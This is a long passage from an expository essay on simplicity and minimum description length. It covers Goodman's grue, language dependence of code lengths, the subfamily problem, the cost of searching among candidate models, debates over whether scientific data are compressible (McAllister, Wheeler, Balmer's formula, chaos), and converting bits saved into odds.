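*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. It argues that a problem such as vision, which took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very simple rule that seems to work is probably a shortcut. The paper proposes using a deliberately low-capacity network to detect shortcuts in a data set. This is sensible for the task with the coloured digits, where even a weak network could learn the misleading rule. It would not have helped with the watermarks, where the misleading rule was the more complex one.

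## How the choice of language and candidates can make a model look simple

Mingard and colleagues had to choose an order for a network's inputs before they could score the complexity of its function, and a different order would have given different scores. Every measure of description length depends on a similar choice. Some critics of Occam's razor conclude that simplicity is a property of descriptions rather than of the things they describe, so anyone can make a favourite hypothesis simple by choosing suitable words.

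### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example. He called an object "grue" if someone first observes it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald seen so far is green, and therefore also grue.

In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds first observed before t are green, and all the others are blue". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates both claims in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen". The longer claim becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the shorter one becomes "all emeralds first observed before t are grue, and all the others are bleen". In that language, "green" is the word whose definition has to mention t.

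Suppose we number the emeralds in order of discovery, and t falls just after emerald 1,048,576. The two claims then have the same form as "always 1" and "1 until flip 1,048,576, then 0", where stating the switch took about 20 extra bits.

| Hypothesis | Bits in the green and blue language | Bits in the grue and bleen language |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 30 | 50 |
| All emeralds are grue | 50 | 30 |

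After a thousand emeralds, both hypotheses fit the data perfectly. Two researchers who use different languages, and who each pick the hypothesis with the shorter total description, will choose different ones. The universal prior would make each of them about a million times as confident in their own hypothesis as in the other's. The invariance theorem doesn't resolve their disagreement, because translating between the languages requires stating t, which takes about 20 bits.

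Counting the definition of "grue" towards a hypothesis's length doesn't settle which hypothesis is simpler, because a grue speaker would count the definition of "green" instead. We can see that a stone is green without checking the date, which is a good reason to have a word for it. But that is a fact about human eyes, and it isn't obvious why it should affect the colour of emeralds that nobody has dug up. Goodman concluded that one can find uniformity anywhere if there is no restriction on which properties count.

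### Straight lines and curves

The choice of coordinates raises the same problem. In polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance r from the centre and its direction, a circle of radius a has the equation r = a. In ordinary coordinates the same circle is x² + y² = a², which has more terms.

Counting a curve's bends works no better. If we plot the distance an object has fallen against time, we get a parabola. If we plot it against the square of the time, we get a straight line, but the graph for an object moving at constant speed, which was straight, now bends. For any two different curves, some change of scale makes the first straight and the second bent.

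The same family of models can also be written with different numbers of parameters. The lines y = ax + b have two parameters, but we can write the same lines as y = (a + c)x + b, with three. We can even describe them with one, by interleaving the digits of the slope and intercept. For example, a slope of 0.375 and an intercept of 0.912 become 0.397152, from which we can recover both numbers.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober reply that parameter counts are a convenient stand-in for the dimension of a family, roughly the number of independent ways in which its members can vary. The family of lines has dimension two in all three descriptions. (The interleaved number doesn't reduce the dimension, because a tiny change in it, from 0.3999… to 0.4, makes the intercept jump from nearly 1 to 0.)

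The VC dimension also stays the same, because it depends only on which patterns of labels a class can produce. Sterkenburg discusses a possible exception in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Treating each pair of observations as a single observation lowers the VC dimension, but it also lowers the sample size, so the relation between capacity and the amount of data needed still holds.

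These measures compare families fairly, but they don't determine which families to consider. Straight lines against time and straight lines against the square of time are two different families with the same dimension and the same VC dimension. Someone who calls the first family "the straight lines" and tries it first has made a choice that neither measure supports.

### A family with one member

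In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), their paper on why simpler theories often predict better, Forster and Sober describe a more direct way to make a model look simple, which they call the subfamily problem. A researcher fits a flexible family of models to the data, then treats the best-fitting member as a family of its own. The new family fits as well as the flexible one but has no adjustable parameters, so it receives no penalty for flexibility.

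The record with 530 heads in 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits to encode with the fair coin and 1,002.7 bits with the family of all coins, including 5.3 for the family's flexibility, so the fair coin is preferred. But the family whose only member is the coin with a bias of 0.53 takes just 997.4 bits, which makes it preferable to both. The same trick works against AIC and BIC. Among polynomials up to degree three, the best-fitting cubic always gets the best score if it is counted as a family with no parameters.

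Forster and Sober answered with an analogy. Suppose a kitchen scale is right on average, and we flip a coin to decide whether to add 10 kilograms to its reading or subtract 10. The altered reading is still right on average, but if we know that we added 10 kilograms, we know that it is too high. In the same way, they argue, the AIC score of a one-member family is right on average over many samples, but we know that it is too favourable when we have built the family to fit the sample at hand.

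Fatollahi and Alishahi argue in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) that this answer rejects too much. Suppose a theory had predicted the curve 5x³ + 6x² + 2x + 7 before anyone took measurements, and the best-fitting cubic then turned out to be that curve. The families, the data and the scores would be the same as in the subfamily problem, but the fit would be strong evidence for the theory. They conclude that trading fit against simplicity is reliable only when researchers have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each candidate. It is therefore unreliable when they build a family after seeing the data or add large numbers of candidates for no particular reason.

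Sterkenburg gives a similar diagnosis, since the guarantees of learning theory cover only classes that researchers fix before they draw a sample.

### What a search costs

Researchers often need to look at the data before they know which candidate to use. They can do so honestly if they list the candidates first and include the bits needed to identify the chosen one in the total description length.

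Suppose a researcher lists M codes in advance and then uses whichever makes the data shortest. If the data come from the chance model, each code has a probability of at most 2⁻ᴷ of saving K bits or more. The probability that at least one of them does so is therefore at most M × 2⁻ᴷ, or 2^(−(K − log₂ M)). Searching among M codes has the same effect as subtracting log₂ M bits from the best code's saving, which is also the number of bits needed to tell a receiver which code was used.

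For example, a researcher has records of 20 patients and wants to predict who recovered. Each of 1,000 genes comes in two versions, and the researcher writes down in advance which version of each gene should predict recovery. The best gene's prediction is correct for 17 of the 20 patients.

To encode the outcomes using this gene, the researcher first states how many predictions were wrong, which takes 4.4 bits. Identifying the three wrong predictions takes another 10.2 bits, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three patients from 20. The total is 14.5 bits instead of 20, which looks like a real regularity. But the researcher also has to specify the gene, which takes another 10 bits.

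| | 20 patients, 17 right | 100 patients, 85 right |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out the outcomes | 20 bits | 100 bits |
| Using a gene chosen in advance | 14.5 bits | 64.5 bits |
| Using the best of 1,000 genes | 24.5 bits | 74.4 bits |

With 20 patients, the search adds more bits than the gene saves. This is the right result, because if recovery were a coin flip, a particular gene would do this well only about once in 776 trials, but the best of 1,000 unrelated genes would do so 72 percent of the time. With 100 patients and the same success rate, there is still a net saving, because the search still adds only 10 bits while the number of bits saved by a real pattern grows with the data.

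If the researcher publishes only the winning gene, readers can't tell that they should subtract 10 bits. They need to know M, which has to count every gene the researcher would have reported if it had won.

The same reasoning resolves the case of the coin with bias 0.53. Someone who chose that bias after seeing 530 heads in 1,000 flips would have chosen 0.54 after seeing 540, so they were in effect searching among the 40 or so coins that 1,000 flips can distinguish. The full family's 5.3-bit penalty for flexibility accounts for this search. If we add the same penalty to the one-member family, the fair coin wins again.

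Counting the bits needed to identify the chosen model among the candidates makes Fatollahi and Alishahi's warning about adding too many candidates more precise. Candidates included without a good reason don't invalidate the result if the researcher counts these bits, and doubling the list adds only one more bit. AIC and BIC, in their usual forms, have no penalty for the length of the list.

Fixing the language and candidates in advance excludes models that people made up to fit the data, but it doesn't help with grue. Someone who has always spoken the grue language fixed it long before seeing these emeralds and didn't search for a language that suited the data, so both emerald hypotheses pass this test.

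### Grünwald's answer to the charge of arbitrariness

Grünwald accepts that minimum description length (MDL) is arbitrary when researchers can encode single hypotheses however they like. But he argues that MDL now restricts which codes they can use, and requires the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code for a family of hypotheses.

The NML code does not depend on how we label the members of the family. If we describe a coin by its chance of landing heads ten times in a row instead of once, the same coin still fits each record best and gives it the same probability. The record with 530 heads therefore still takes 1,002.7 bits.

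With a uniform prior, the code length depends on which parameter the prior is uniform over. If every bias is equally plausible, the record takes 1,002.1 bits. If every chance of ten heads in a row is equally plausible, it takes about 1,007 bits, because this prior gives half its probability to coins with a bias above 0.93. Jeffreys's prior avoids this problem because its formula adjusts to the choice of parameter.

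Grünwald concedes that some arbitrariness remains when researchers compare infinitely many families, because no code can treat them all equally. It also remains when they have to divide one large family into smaller ones. For example, the family of coins whose chance of heads may depend on the previous flip has two parameters, the chance of heads after heads and the chance of heads after tails. The usual simpler family inside it makes the two chances equal, which gives ordinary coins. But the larger family also contains another one-parameter family, the coins that repeat their last result with some fixed probability, whether it was heads or tails.

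If half of 1,000 flips are heads and about 700 repeat the previous result, ordinary coins can't compress the record at all, while repeating coins compress it to about 886 bits. If we had recorded each flip as "same" as or "different" from the one before, the repeating coins would have counted as ordinary coins.

Grünwald says that there are good reasons to start with ordinary coins, such as ease of interpretation, but that there may be no reason to think them more likely. He calls this arbitrariness "infinitely milder" than a free choice of code for hypotheses. He also argues that it is unavoidable, because every method that selects a model and its parameters together has to divide up the possibilities somehow, and treating them all alike leads to extreme overfitting. In this example, a researcher who can't decide between the two families can include both with only one extra bit.

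This is a good answer for someone comparing a short list of families, but it avoids the problem of grue only by giving up the comparison between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Each is a single hypothesis, and so a family with no flexibility to penalise. Both fit every emerald observed so far, so without a code for hypotheses they tie.

John Norton thinks that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the subject, and that only such facts could break the tie. On his view, a short description is a guide to truth only if the language already suits the subject, so that true claims come out short. Sterkenburg defends the preference for simplicity against Norton, but agrees that learning theory can't justify any particular way of dividing up the possibilities.

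### Models that people can store and share

People nevertheless agree widely about which models are simple. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain the preference for simple models without assuming that nature is simple. They start from the need to decide whom to trust and learn from. Nobody can watch a doctor or a pilot in every situation, so people look for signs of understanding, such as a clear explanation of the principle behind a decision.

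Queloz and Beckmann describe four pressures that this need and the limits of human memory place on people's models. A model has to predict well, and people have to be able to remember it and work with it. Experts also have to be able to show others quickly that they understand it, and teachers have to be able to pass it on. Memory alone would allow fairly messy models, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that demonstrating understanding and teaching push people much further, towards a few general principles that fit into a conversation.

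They express this by weighting the length of the model by λ in the MDL sum: L(D | M) + λL(M). When λ is 1, this is ordinary MDL. Suppose a rule takes 30 extra bits to state and saves 40 bits on the data. Including it shortens the total when λ is 1 but lengthens it when λ is 2, because stating it then counts as 60 bits. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying one culture may have reason to set it low. A weight above 1 only makes the method more cautious. With a weight below 1, the total may no longer be the length of any possible code, so the limits on how much compression can arise by chance may no longer apply.

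Their example from logic shows that a smaller vocabulary doesn't always reduce total length. A single connective meaning "not both" can replace "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", but "A if and only if B" then becomes a formula with twelve letters. The language has a shorter definition, but its formulas are so much longer that the total increases for everyday reasoning. The reduction is still a discovery for a logician studying how the connectives depend on one another.

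They also compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. One is Johannes Kepler's three laws of planetary motion. The other is copying the records in shorthand, which would also have saved space but wouldn't have helped predict where Venus would be. Kepler's laws use regularities in the planets' motion, while shorthand uses regularities in the notation, and a saving in bits doesn't by itself show which kind of regularity produced it.

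This is a convincing account of why people favour models that are easy to state. It may also help to explain why no community speaks the grue language, since a colour word is easier to teach if its meaning doesn't depend on the date. It is a more limited defence of simple models, because what is easy to store and share depends on the people who share it. The pressure to communicate can also favour different models from the pressure to avoid overfitting, although Queloz and Beckmann say that the two converge. The family of sine curves takes one line to teach, yet it can fit any pattern of labels. Large climate models and neural networks predict well, although nobody could explain one in full to a student.

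### What survives a change of language

Suppose two researchers choose different languages before they see any data, and each translates the other's hypotheses faithfully. A hypothesis gives every record the same probability in both languages, so any comparison that depends only on those probabilities comes out the same. This includes the evidence against a chance model, the Bayes factor between two single hypotheses, and the NML comparison of two families. Changing units makes no difference either, because measuring in centimetres instead of metres divides every model's probability density for each measurement by 100, which leaves the ratios between models unchanged.

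Changing the language can change a hypothesis's length and its number of terms or bends. A prior that is uniform in one language may be far from uniform in another. Researchers may also disagree about which families of models to try first.

Changing the language can reverse only small differences in length. Suppose that translating a hypothesis from either language into the other never adds more than c bits. If one hypothesis is more than 2c bits shorter than another in the first language, it is also shorter in the second, because translation can lengthen the shorter one by at most c bits and shorten the longer one by at most c bits. For green and grue, c is about 20 bits, so changing the language cannot reverse a difference of more than about 40 bits.

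If a hypothesis says that emeralds switch between green and blue at 100 unrelated points among the first 1,048,576, listing those points takes nearly 1,500 bits. Using the grue language instead of English changes that figure only slightly, so speakers of both languages will agree that "all emeralds are green" is simpler. A third language could have a short word for that exact pattern of switches, but then a dictionary between it and English would need about 1,500 bits.

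The 20-bit difference between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" is small enough that a change of language can eliminate it. The two speakers can keep disagreeing no matter how many emeralds they examine before t. If the first emerald found after t is green, the grue hypothesis is false, but the same hypothesis with a later t will still fit every emerald examined so far.

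## Whether the data of nature are compressible

Changing the language used to describe data can cancel a 20-bit reduction in length, but not a reduction of thousands of bits. If one short rule shortens a scientist's observations by thousands of bits, people using any ordinary language will agree that chance did not produce them. Many scientists have assumed that observations can be compressed this way, and some philosophers define a law of nature as whatever compresses them.

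The physicist Ernst Mach argued in the nineteenth century that scientific laws save labour. When light passes from air into water, the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the outgoing angle is always the same number. Someone who knows this rule, Snell's law, can work out any outgoing angle without a long table. Solomonoff wrote in 1964 that scientists can turn each law into a compact code for the data behind it. As an example, the physicist Paul Davies noted that an astronomer can calculate the planets' positions over some period from their positions and velocities at one moment.

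*The Halting Probability Omega* adds that a theory is worth having only if it is much shorter than the data, because some theory as long as the data will always fit. The paper traces this condition to Leibniz. Hermann Weyl made the same point in 1932, saying that the idea of a law becomes empty if laws can be as complicated as we like.

Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, defends a stronger view, the algorithmic theory, on which a law of nature is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all the data about the universe. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed something similar, but his laws are true statements, while Wheeler's are procedures for regenerating data. If the universe's data were not compressible, there would be no laws in Wheeler's sense.

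### McAllister's objection

The philosopher James McAllister (2003) argues in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* that raw data are incompressible. He says every reading depends partly on the phenomenon under study and partly on perturbations that follow no pattern, such as friction, dirt, temperature changes and the observer's habits. He thinks people believe data are compressible because they picture data that scientists have already cleaned up.

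McAllister's historical evidence comes from scientists who were trying to fit curves to data by any means that worked. His examples are Kepler's first law of planetary motion, Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, and Planck's law of radiation. None of them reproduces its data exactly. Balmer's formula came within one part in 40,000, which McAllister calls impressive but not a compression.

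McAllister also argues that raw data pass statistical tests for randomness. Wheeler finds this unconvincing. One of the tests looks for signs of a random walk, and the digits of π pass it even though a short program can generate them. Another test looks for correlations between readings. Readings of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 seem closely related, but McAllister points out that moving the zero of the scale turns them into −1, 0 and 1. Wheeler replies that moving the zero is the kind of processing that McAllister's argument about raw data was meant to exclude.

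Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005 that dozens if not hundreds of papers had used minimum message length, Wallace's version of the two-part code, to compress real data on subjects from protein structure to wildfires.

McAllister replied the same year, in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005), that such a message still has to list how far each reading departs from the pattern. He calls this "enumerative compression" and distinguishes it from compression by an algorithm. He adds that if the universe contains infinitely many data, the list of departures is also infinite, so the message is no shorter than the data.

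Wheeler answers that the universe may be finite, and that his definition puts no limit on how much listed data may accompany an algorithm. The first answer makes the matter depend on cosmology, which seems unnecessary. If a pattern shortens each reading from 12 bits to 4, it saves 8 bits per reading, and this rate is well defined even for an endless record. The second answer creates a difficulty for Wheeler's theory, because the shortest description of the universe would be a single string of bits, and his definition doesn't explain how to decide which bits belong to the laws and which to the listed data.

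### Balmer's formula in bits

Balmer's own figures show that an inexact law can compress data. His formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's lines is:

wavelength = h × m² ÷ (m² − 4), for m = 3, 4, 5 and so on

Here h is 3,645.6, in units of a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Balmer found the formula using four lines that Ångström had measured. For m = 3 it gives 6,562.08, and Ångström measured 6,562.10. The largest error among the four was 0.1. Balmer then calculated a fifth line, which he had never heard of, and a colleague told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured that line and several more.

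Suppose we want to send someone Ångström's four wavelengths, to the nearest tenth of a unit, and Vogel's next five, to the nearest whole unit. We agree that all of them lie between 3,000 and 7,000. Each of Ångström's figures is then one of 40,000 possible values and takes 15.3 bits, and each of Vogel's takes 12. Alternatively, we can send the formula, the value of h and the difference between each figure and the formula. If we allow 40 bits for the formula and let each difference be up to five steps either way, the totals are:

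| Bits needed for | Ångström's four lines | All nine lines |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 40 | 40 |
| The value of h | 15 | 15 |
| The differences | 14 | 31 |
| Total with the formula | 69 | 86 |
| Writing out the wavelengths | 61 | 121 |

With four lines, the formula takes more bits to state than it saves. With nine, it saves 35 bits compared with the list, and the receiver can still recover every figure exactly, including the errors. The list could itself be shortened by up to 18 bits without any formula, because the lines come in order of wavelength. The formula would still be ahead by about 16 bits, and each new line would add to the lead.

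The formula accounts for none of the 31 bits used to encode the differences. Some of the differences are noise of the kind McAllister describes, and no formula could have matched everyone's measurements, since five observers' figures for hydrogen's red line ranged from 6,559.5 to 6,565.6. But the differences had some pattern. Balmer noticed that Vogel's and Huggins's figures were nearly always a little below the formula's, as if h were 3,645, and that a small correction could bring one observer's results into line with another's.

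McAllister is right that a law rarely accounts for all of a record, and his conclusion that laws pick out patterns that data exhibit "with a certain noise" describes Balmer's formula well. But a record is incompressible only if no part of it can be shortened, and a law that predicts the first four digits of each reading shortens the record even if it does not predict the fifth.

However, large savings from compression need not come from laws. In *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, Pence, Seaman and White (2009) compressed 1,632 images, stored at 16 bits per pixel, that a telescope camera in Chile took in one night. If the random variation between pixels has a standard deviation of 18 brightness levels, about 6 bits per pixel are noise, which no lossless method can remove. A good method needs roughly one bit more, so the image shrinks by a factor of 16 ÷ 7,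 or 2.3. The real images shrank by a factor of 2.1 on average.

The stars and galaxies made almost no difference to compression, because they covered only a few percent of most images. The images that compressed best were calibration frames with an exposure time of zero. Most of the saving therefore came from the camera's number format, which leaves room for much larger differences between neighbouring pixels than usually occur. McAllister's remark about moving the zero has some force here, because how far data compress depends on the baseline, and a wasteful way of recording makes almost anything compressible.

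### A short rule with a long starting point

Some systems are hard to compress even without outside perturbations, because their own rule magnifies small differences. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, explain this with a one-line rule: double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part, and repeat.

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again, so the sequence goes round in a cycle. Starting from 0.301, it gives almost the same numbers at first:

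| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.056 |

The error doubles at every step, and after eight steps the two sequences have nothing in common. Systems that magnify small differences exponentially are called chaotic.

In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. So 0.11010000… becomes 0.1010000…, then 0.010000…. Repeating the rule only reveals the digits of the starting point one after another. To predict the first ten binary digits after 1,000 steps, we must know the starting point to 1,010 digits, and each further step requires one more.

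Since only a few strings are compressible, nearly every starting point has digits that no short program can print. The number 0.3 is an exception because its binary digits repeat. Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that the sequence from a typical starting point is incompressible, although the law that generates it is very short. They think Paul Davies confused the law with its output when he wrote that chaotic systems are not algorithmically compressible.

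Here too, data are incompressible only relative to a baseline. If someone records 1,000 successive values to ten binary digits each, the table takes 10,000 bits. But each value repeats nine digits of the one before, so the table can be rebuilt from the law and the first 1,009 digits of the starting point, a saving of nearly 90 percent. The law cannot shorten the table below one bit per step, so it would save nothing if the observer had recorded only the first digit of each value.

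### Laws and initial conditions

Newton separated the laws of nature from initial conditions. He noted that the planets all go round the sun in the same direction in nearly matching orbits, while comets do not, and he attributed this to how the system began, not to his laws. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought this distinction was a greater contribution than the law of gravity. A description of nature therefore has two parts, the laws and the initial conditions, and evidence that one is short does not show that the other is.

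Davies's claim that Newton's laws compress planetary positions is safe for positions "over some interval". But three bodies attracting one another by gravity usually move chaotically, so computing their positions over a longer interval requires more digits for the starting positions.

Turbulent fluids are a harder case. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern them, fit on one line, but describing the state of a flow takes roughly R^(9/4) numbers, where R measures how strongly the flow tends to become turbulent. If R is a million, that is about 30 trillion numbers. Nobody can measure that many, so nobody can compare a long simulation with a real flow in detail. Physicists trust the equations because they correctly predict velocities over short periods, averages over long ones, and statistical features of the flow. The equations therefore compress only some summaries of the data.

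Part of the problem is choosing which quantities to record. *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2020) compares describing a fluid by the position and momentum of every molecule with describing it by a few fields such as temperature and velocity. The second description holds far less information and is much easier to compress. Lewis Fry Richardson's original equations for weather forecasting were correct but unsuitable, because they also described fast waves that are irrelevant to the weather. Forecasts became practical after John von Neumann and Jule Charney saw the need for equations that leave these waves out.

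We may also be unable to find the law behind compressible data. Chibbaro and Vulpiani consider someone who has only a long series of measurements and predicts by looking for an earlier moment that resembles the present. If the system's behaviour has six dimensions and the observer wants about one percent accuracy, this takes around 10¹² measurements, and each extra dimension multiplies that number by 100. They conclude that calling the world comprehensible because it is compressible is a truism, equivalent to saying that there are laws.

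Wheeler grants that scientists who study one small part of nature may find it incompressible, but he thinks the whole could still be compressible. His example is Rule 30, a model by Stephen Wolfram in which each cell in a row is on or off. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour were both off at the last step, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour's last state. Otherwise it takes the opposite state. Starting from a single cell that is on, the rule produces an irregular pattern. Someone who saw only a small patch would struggle to find a shorter description of it, but a few lines of code can generate the whole pattern.

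This shows that a universe with local disorder can have a short description, but not that ours does. Rule 30 has a short description because it starts from a single cell. If its first row were a patternless string of a billion cells, the full description would need those billion bits as well, though it would still be much shorter than a history of many steps. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) describes an even more favourable case, a hypothetical two-dimensional world whose matter forms the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape generated by one short formula. That world has no separate initial conditions to describe. Nobody knows how long a description our own universe's initial conditions would need.

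Quantum mechanics may limit compression further. If the outcomes of quantum measurements are truly random, no law determines them, and Wheeler expects that probabilistic laws would then compress the data only with some loss. This seems too pessimistic, because a probabilistic law allows lossless but partial compression whenever its probabilities are uneven. The code built on a 0.7 coin, for example, recovered all 1,000 flips from 881 bits, although nothing determined any single flip.

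### Patterns in the equations of physics

If the data compress because the laws are simple, the laws themselves may show a pattern. In *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) counted the variables, constants and operations, such as multiplication and square roots, in four collections of formulas and ranked them by how often they occurred. The collections were 100 equations from Richard Feynman's lectures, 78 from Wikipedia's list of equations named after people, 852 from a handbook of physics, and 71 proposed formulas for the energy that drove the rapid expansion of the early universe.

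In ordinary language, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Symbols in the formulas followed a steeper, exponential rule, and in the first three collections each symbol appeared about 28 percent less often than the one ranked above it. In the handbook, variables made up 27 percent of all symbols, multiplication 22 percent, division 10 percent and the sine function less than 1 percent. The evidence from all four collections favoured the exponential rule over Zipf's law by a factor of more than ten billion.

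The researchers generated 100 collections of random formulas with the same lengths as Feynman's to see what chance would produce. The random formulas used all the operations of each kind about equally often. Operations on a single quantity, such as a logarithm or a square root, make up about a third of the symbols in a long random formula, but they never made up more than a fifth in the real collections.

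The pattern makes formulas shorter to write. A code built on the exponential rule needs about 3.0 bits per symbol, compared with 4.2 for a code that treats all 19 symbols in the Feynman collection alike. An average equation from that collection then takes about 36 bits instead of 50. But these figures don't directly measure how far the equations compress observations.

Much of the pattern has an explanation that does not depend on what nature is like. The units on both sides of an equation have to match, which favours multiplying and dividing quantities. Exponentials and sines are rare because they accept only pure numbers (the sine of three metres is meaningless). These constraints apply to false equations as much as to true ones. Notation also affects how often symbols appear. Cosmologists often choose units in which constants such as the speed of light equal 1, which removes many multiplications.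 Constantin and colleagues give this as one reason why symbol frequencies fell more slowly in the cosmological collection.

That collection is also the best evidence against treating the pattern as a sign that an equation is true. All 71 formulas are candidates for the same quantity, so most of them must be wrong, yet they follow nearly the same rule as the established equations. Both groups were written by people trained in the same habits.

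Constantin and colleagues suggest that the pattern may still reflect a "meta-law" of nature. To test this, they propose having a computer evolve formulas constrained only to fit data from physical phenomena. If these formulas showed the same frequencies, human convention could not be the whole explanation. The researchers say that preliminary experiments support the idea. The test would be stronger if it varied the operations available to the computer, since those also come from human mathematics. The study also left out every law containing a derivative or an integral, including Newton's second law, the Navier–Stokes equations and Schrödinger's equation.

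### Scientists choose what to study

Textbook equations are a selected sample, because they cover only phenomena that scientists managed to describe with equations. The formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g the strength of gravity, ignores friction, air resistance and wide swings, and laboratories are built to make such factors small. The regularity of a data set can also come from the experimenter. Chibbaro and Vulpiani point out that someone testing Snell's law can increase the incoming angle in equal steps, which makes the list of incoming angles compressible, or pick the angles at random, which does not. In both cases, the law shortens only the list of outgoing angles, which can be calculated from the incoming ones.

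This selection can explain why published science makes nature look simpler than it is. A physicist who had studied only pendulums and planets would overestimate how often a short rule works, and anyone who expects the next problem in ecology to be as easy is generalizing from an unrepresentative sample. Selection may also explain part of the pattern in the Feynman equations, because they are the ones a good lecturer would choose.

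Selection by scientists can't explain how compressible the best cases are. Suppose all data were fair coin flips, and scientists collected 2⁴⁰ records, about a trillion, and published only the one that compressed best with a fixed code. The chance that any of them would shrink by 60 bits or more is at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a million. A law that saves 8 bits on each of 10,000 readings saves 80,000 bits. Choosing among chance records could not realistically produce that, so there must be some real regularities for scientists to select.

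Selection also doesn't explain why isolating a system works. Chibbaro and Vulpiani attribute this to two lucky facts. One is that distant events usually have little effect on what happens here and now. The other is that physicists can often describe a phenomenon at one scale without the details of smaller ones, as when they treat water as a continuous fluid. If either had been false, removing friction from a pendulum would not have left a simple rule. And the planets, like the white stars in which Huggins found hydrogen's ultraviolet lines, were regular enough without anyone isolating them.

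### Observers need regularities

Living things depend on repeating patterns. *Why Mathematics Works So Well* (2015) argues that a totally random universe would contain no life, so anyone who asks why there are regularities must live in a universe that has some. This is a form of the anthropic principle, which says that what we observe must be compatible with our existence. The article acknowledges that the principle doesn't explain why the universe has regularities.

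Richard Swinburne makes this point with a story in *The Existence of God* (1979). A kidnapper locks a victim in a room with a machine that shuffles ten decks of cards and draws one card from each. Unless all ten are the ace of hearts, a bomb will kill the victim before he sees the draw. The machine draws ten aces of hearts. The victim could not have seen any other result, but he still has good reason to ask why it happened, since the chance was about one in 10¹⁷. Swinburne thinks the order of nature needs explaining in the same way, and his explanation is God.

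The story assumes that we know the odds, as we do with a shuffled deck of cards, but no one has a collection of universes to count. The philosopher J. L. Mackie therefore replied to Swinburne that any judgement about how probable an orderly universe is must come before experience, and that its order may be a brute fact, with no explanation. The counting argument doesn't help Swinburne, because the scarcity of compressible strings makes compressible data improbable only if something like a fair coin produced the data. Brian Davies (1983), in *Mackie on the Argument From Design*, defends Swinburne but concedes that experience gives no reason to think order unlikely without God. He finds it arbitrary to stop asking for causes at this point, but admits that it is hard to say how to defend that judgement.

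Even if we accept the anthropic argument, it accounts for too little regularity. Our existence requires stable chemistry on one planet for a few billion years. It doesn't require hydrogen in distant stars to follow Balmer's formula, or the laws to go on holding tomorrow. A universe that was regular until this morning and random from then on would also have contained us up to now. To rule it out, one could argue that a single law holding everywhere is simpler, and so more probable, than one that stops at a particular place or time. But that argument assumes simplicity is a guide to truth, the same premise needed to prefer "always 1" to "1 until flip 1,048,576, then 0".

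*Law without law* (2017) explicitly adopts such a premise. It starts from observers instead of a physical world, and postulates that a version of the universal prior gives the probability of each observer's next state. It then proves that regularities tend to persist, in the sense that if an observer's states have all passed some computable test for long enough, later ones will probably pass it too. With high probability, the observer will seem to live in a world with simple probabilistic laws. A shorter account, *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), compares the way observers would acquire these regularities to catching a cold, with no external laws of nature involved.

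The postulate explains why regularities should continue tomorrow, which the anthropic argument could not. But it assumes from the start that compressible experience is more probable, as does the premise that a random program generates the world. If fair coin flips determined observers' next states instead, the regularities they observe would soon break down.

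## How far to trust a simple model under uncertainty

After finding a short description of some data, we still have to decide how strongly to believe it and whether to act on it. Code lengths help with both because we can convert them into odds.

### From bits to odds

If model A encodes a record in b fewer bits than model B, then A gives the record 2ᵇ times the probability that B gives it. Someone who began with even odds between A and B should now favour A by 2ᵇ to 1.

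| Bits saved by A | Odds for A against B | Probability of A, if only A and B are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 99.9999% |

Prior odds enter the calculation as extra bits. Grünwald and Roos give each model a weight and add −log₂ of that weight to its code length. Someone who thought B was eight times as probable as A before seeing the data would therefore subtract three bits from A's lead.

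These odds compare only the candidate models. Suppose 1,000 flips give 500 heads, and the only candidates are the fair coin and the family of all coins. The family's code is 5.3 bits longer, so the odds for the fair coin are 40 to 1, and its probability is 98 percent. But if 700 of the flips repeated the previous result, a family of coins that repeat their last result with some fixed probability would encode the same record in about 114 fewer bits than the fair coin. Adding that family to the candidates leaves the odds between the first two at 40 to 1, but lowers the fair coin's probability to about one in 2 × 10³⁴.

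Adding "something else" to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because a hypothesis that vague assigns no particular probability to the data and so has no code length. A general-purpose compression program is a partial substitute. If it encodes the data in far fewer bits than a listed hypothesis does, that can show the hypothesis is wrong before we know what should replace it.

### One model or an average of several

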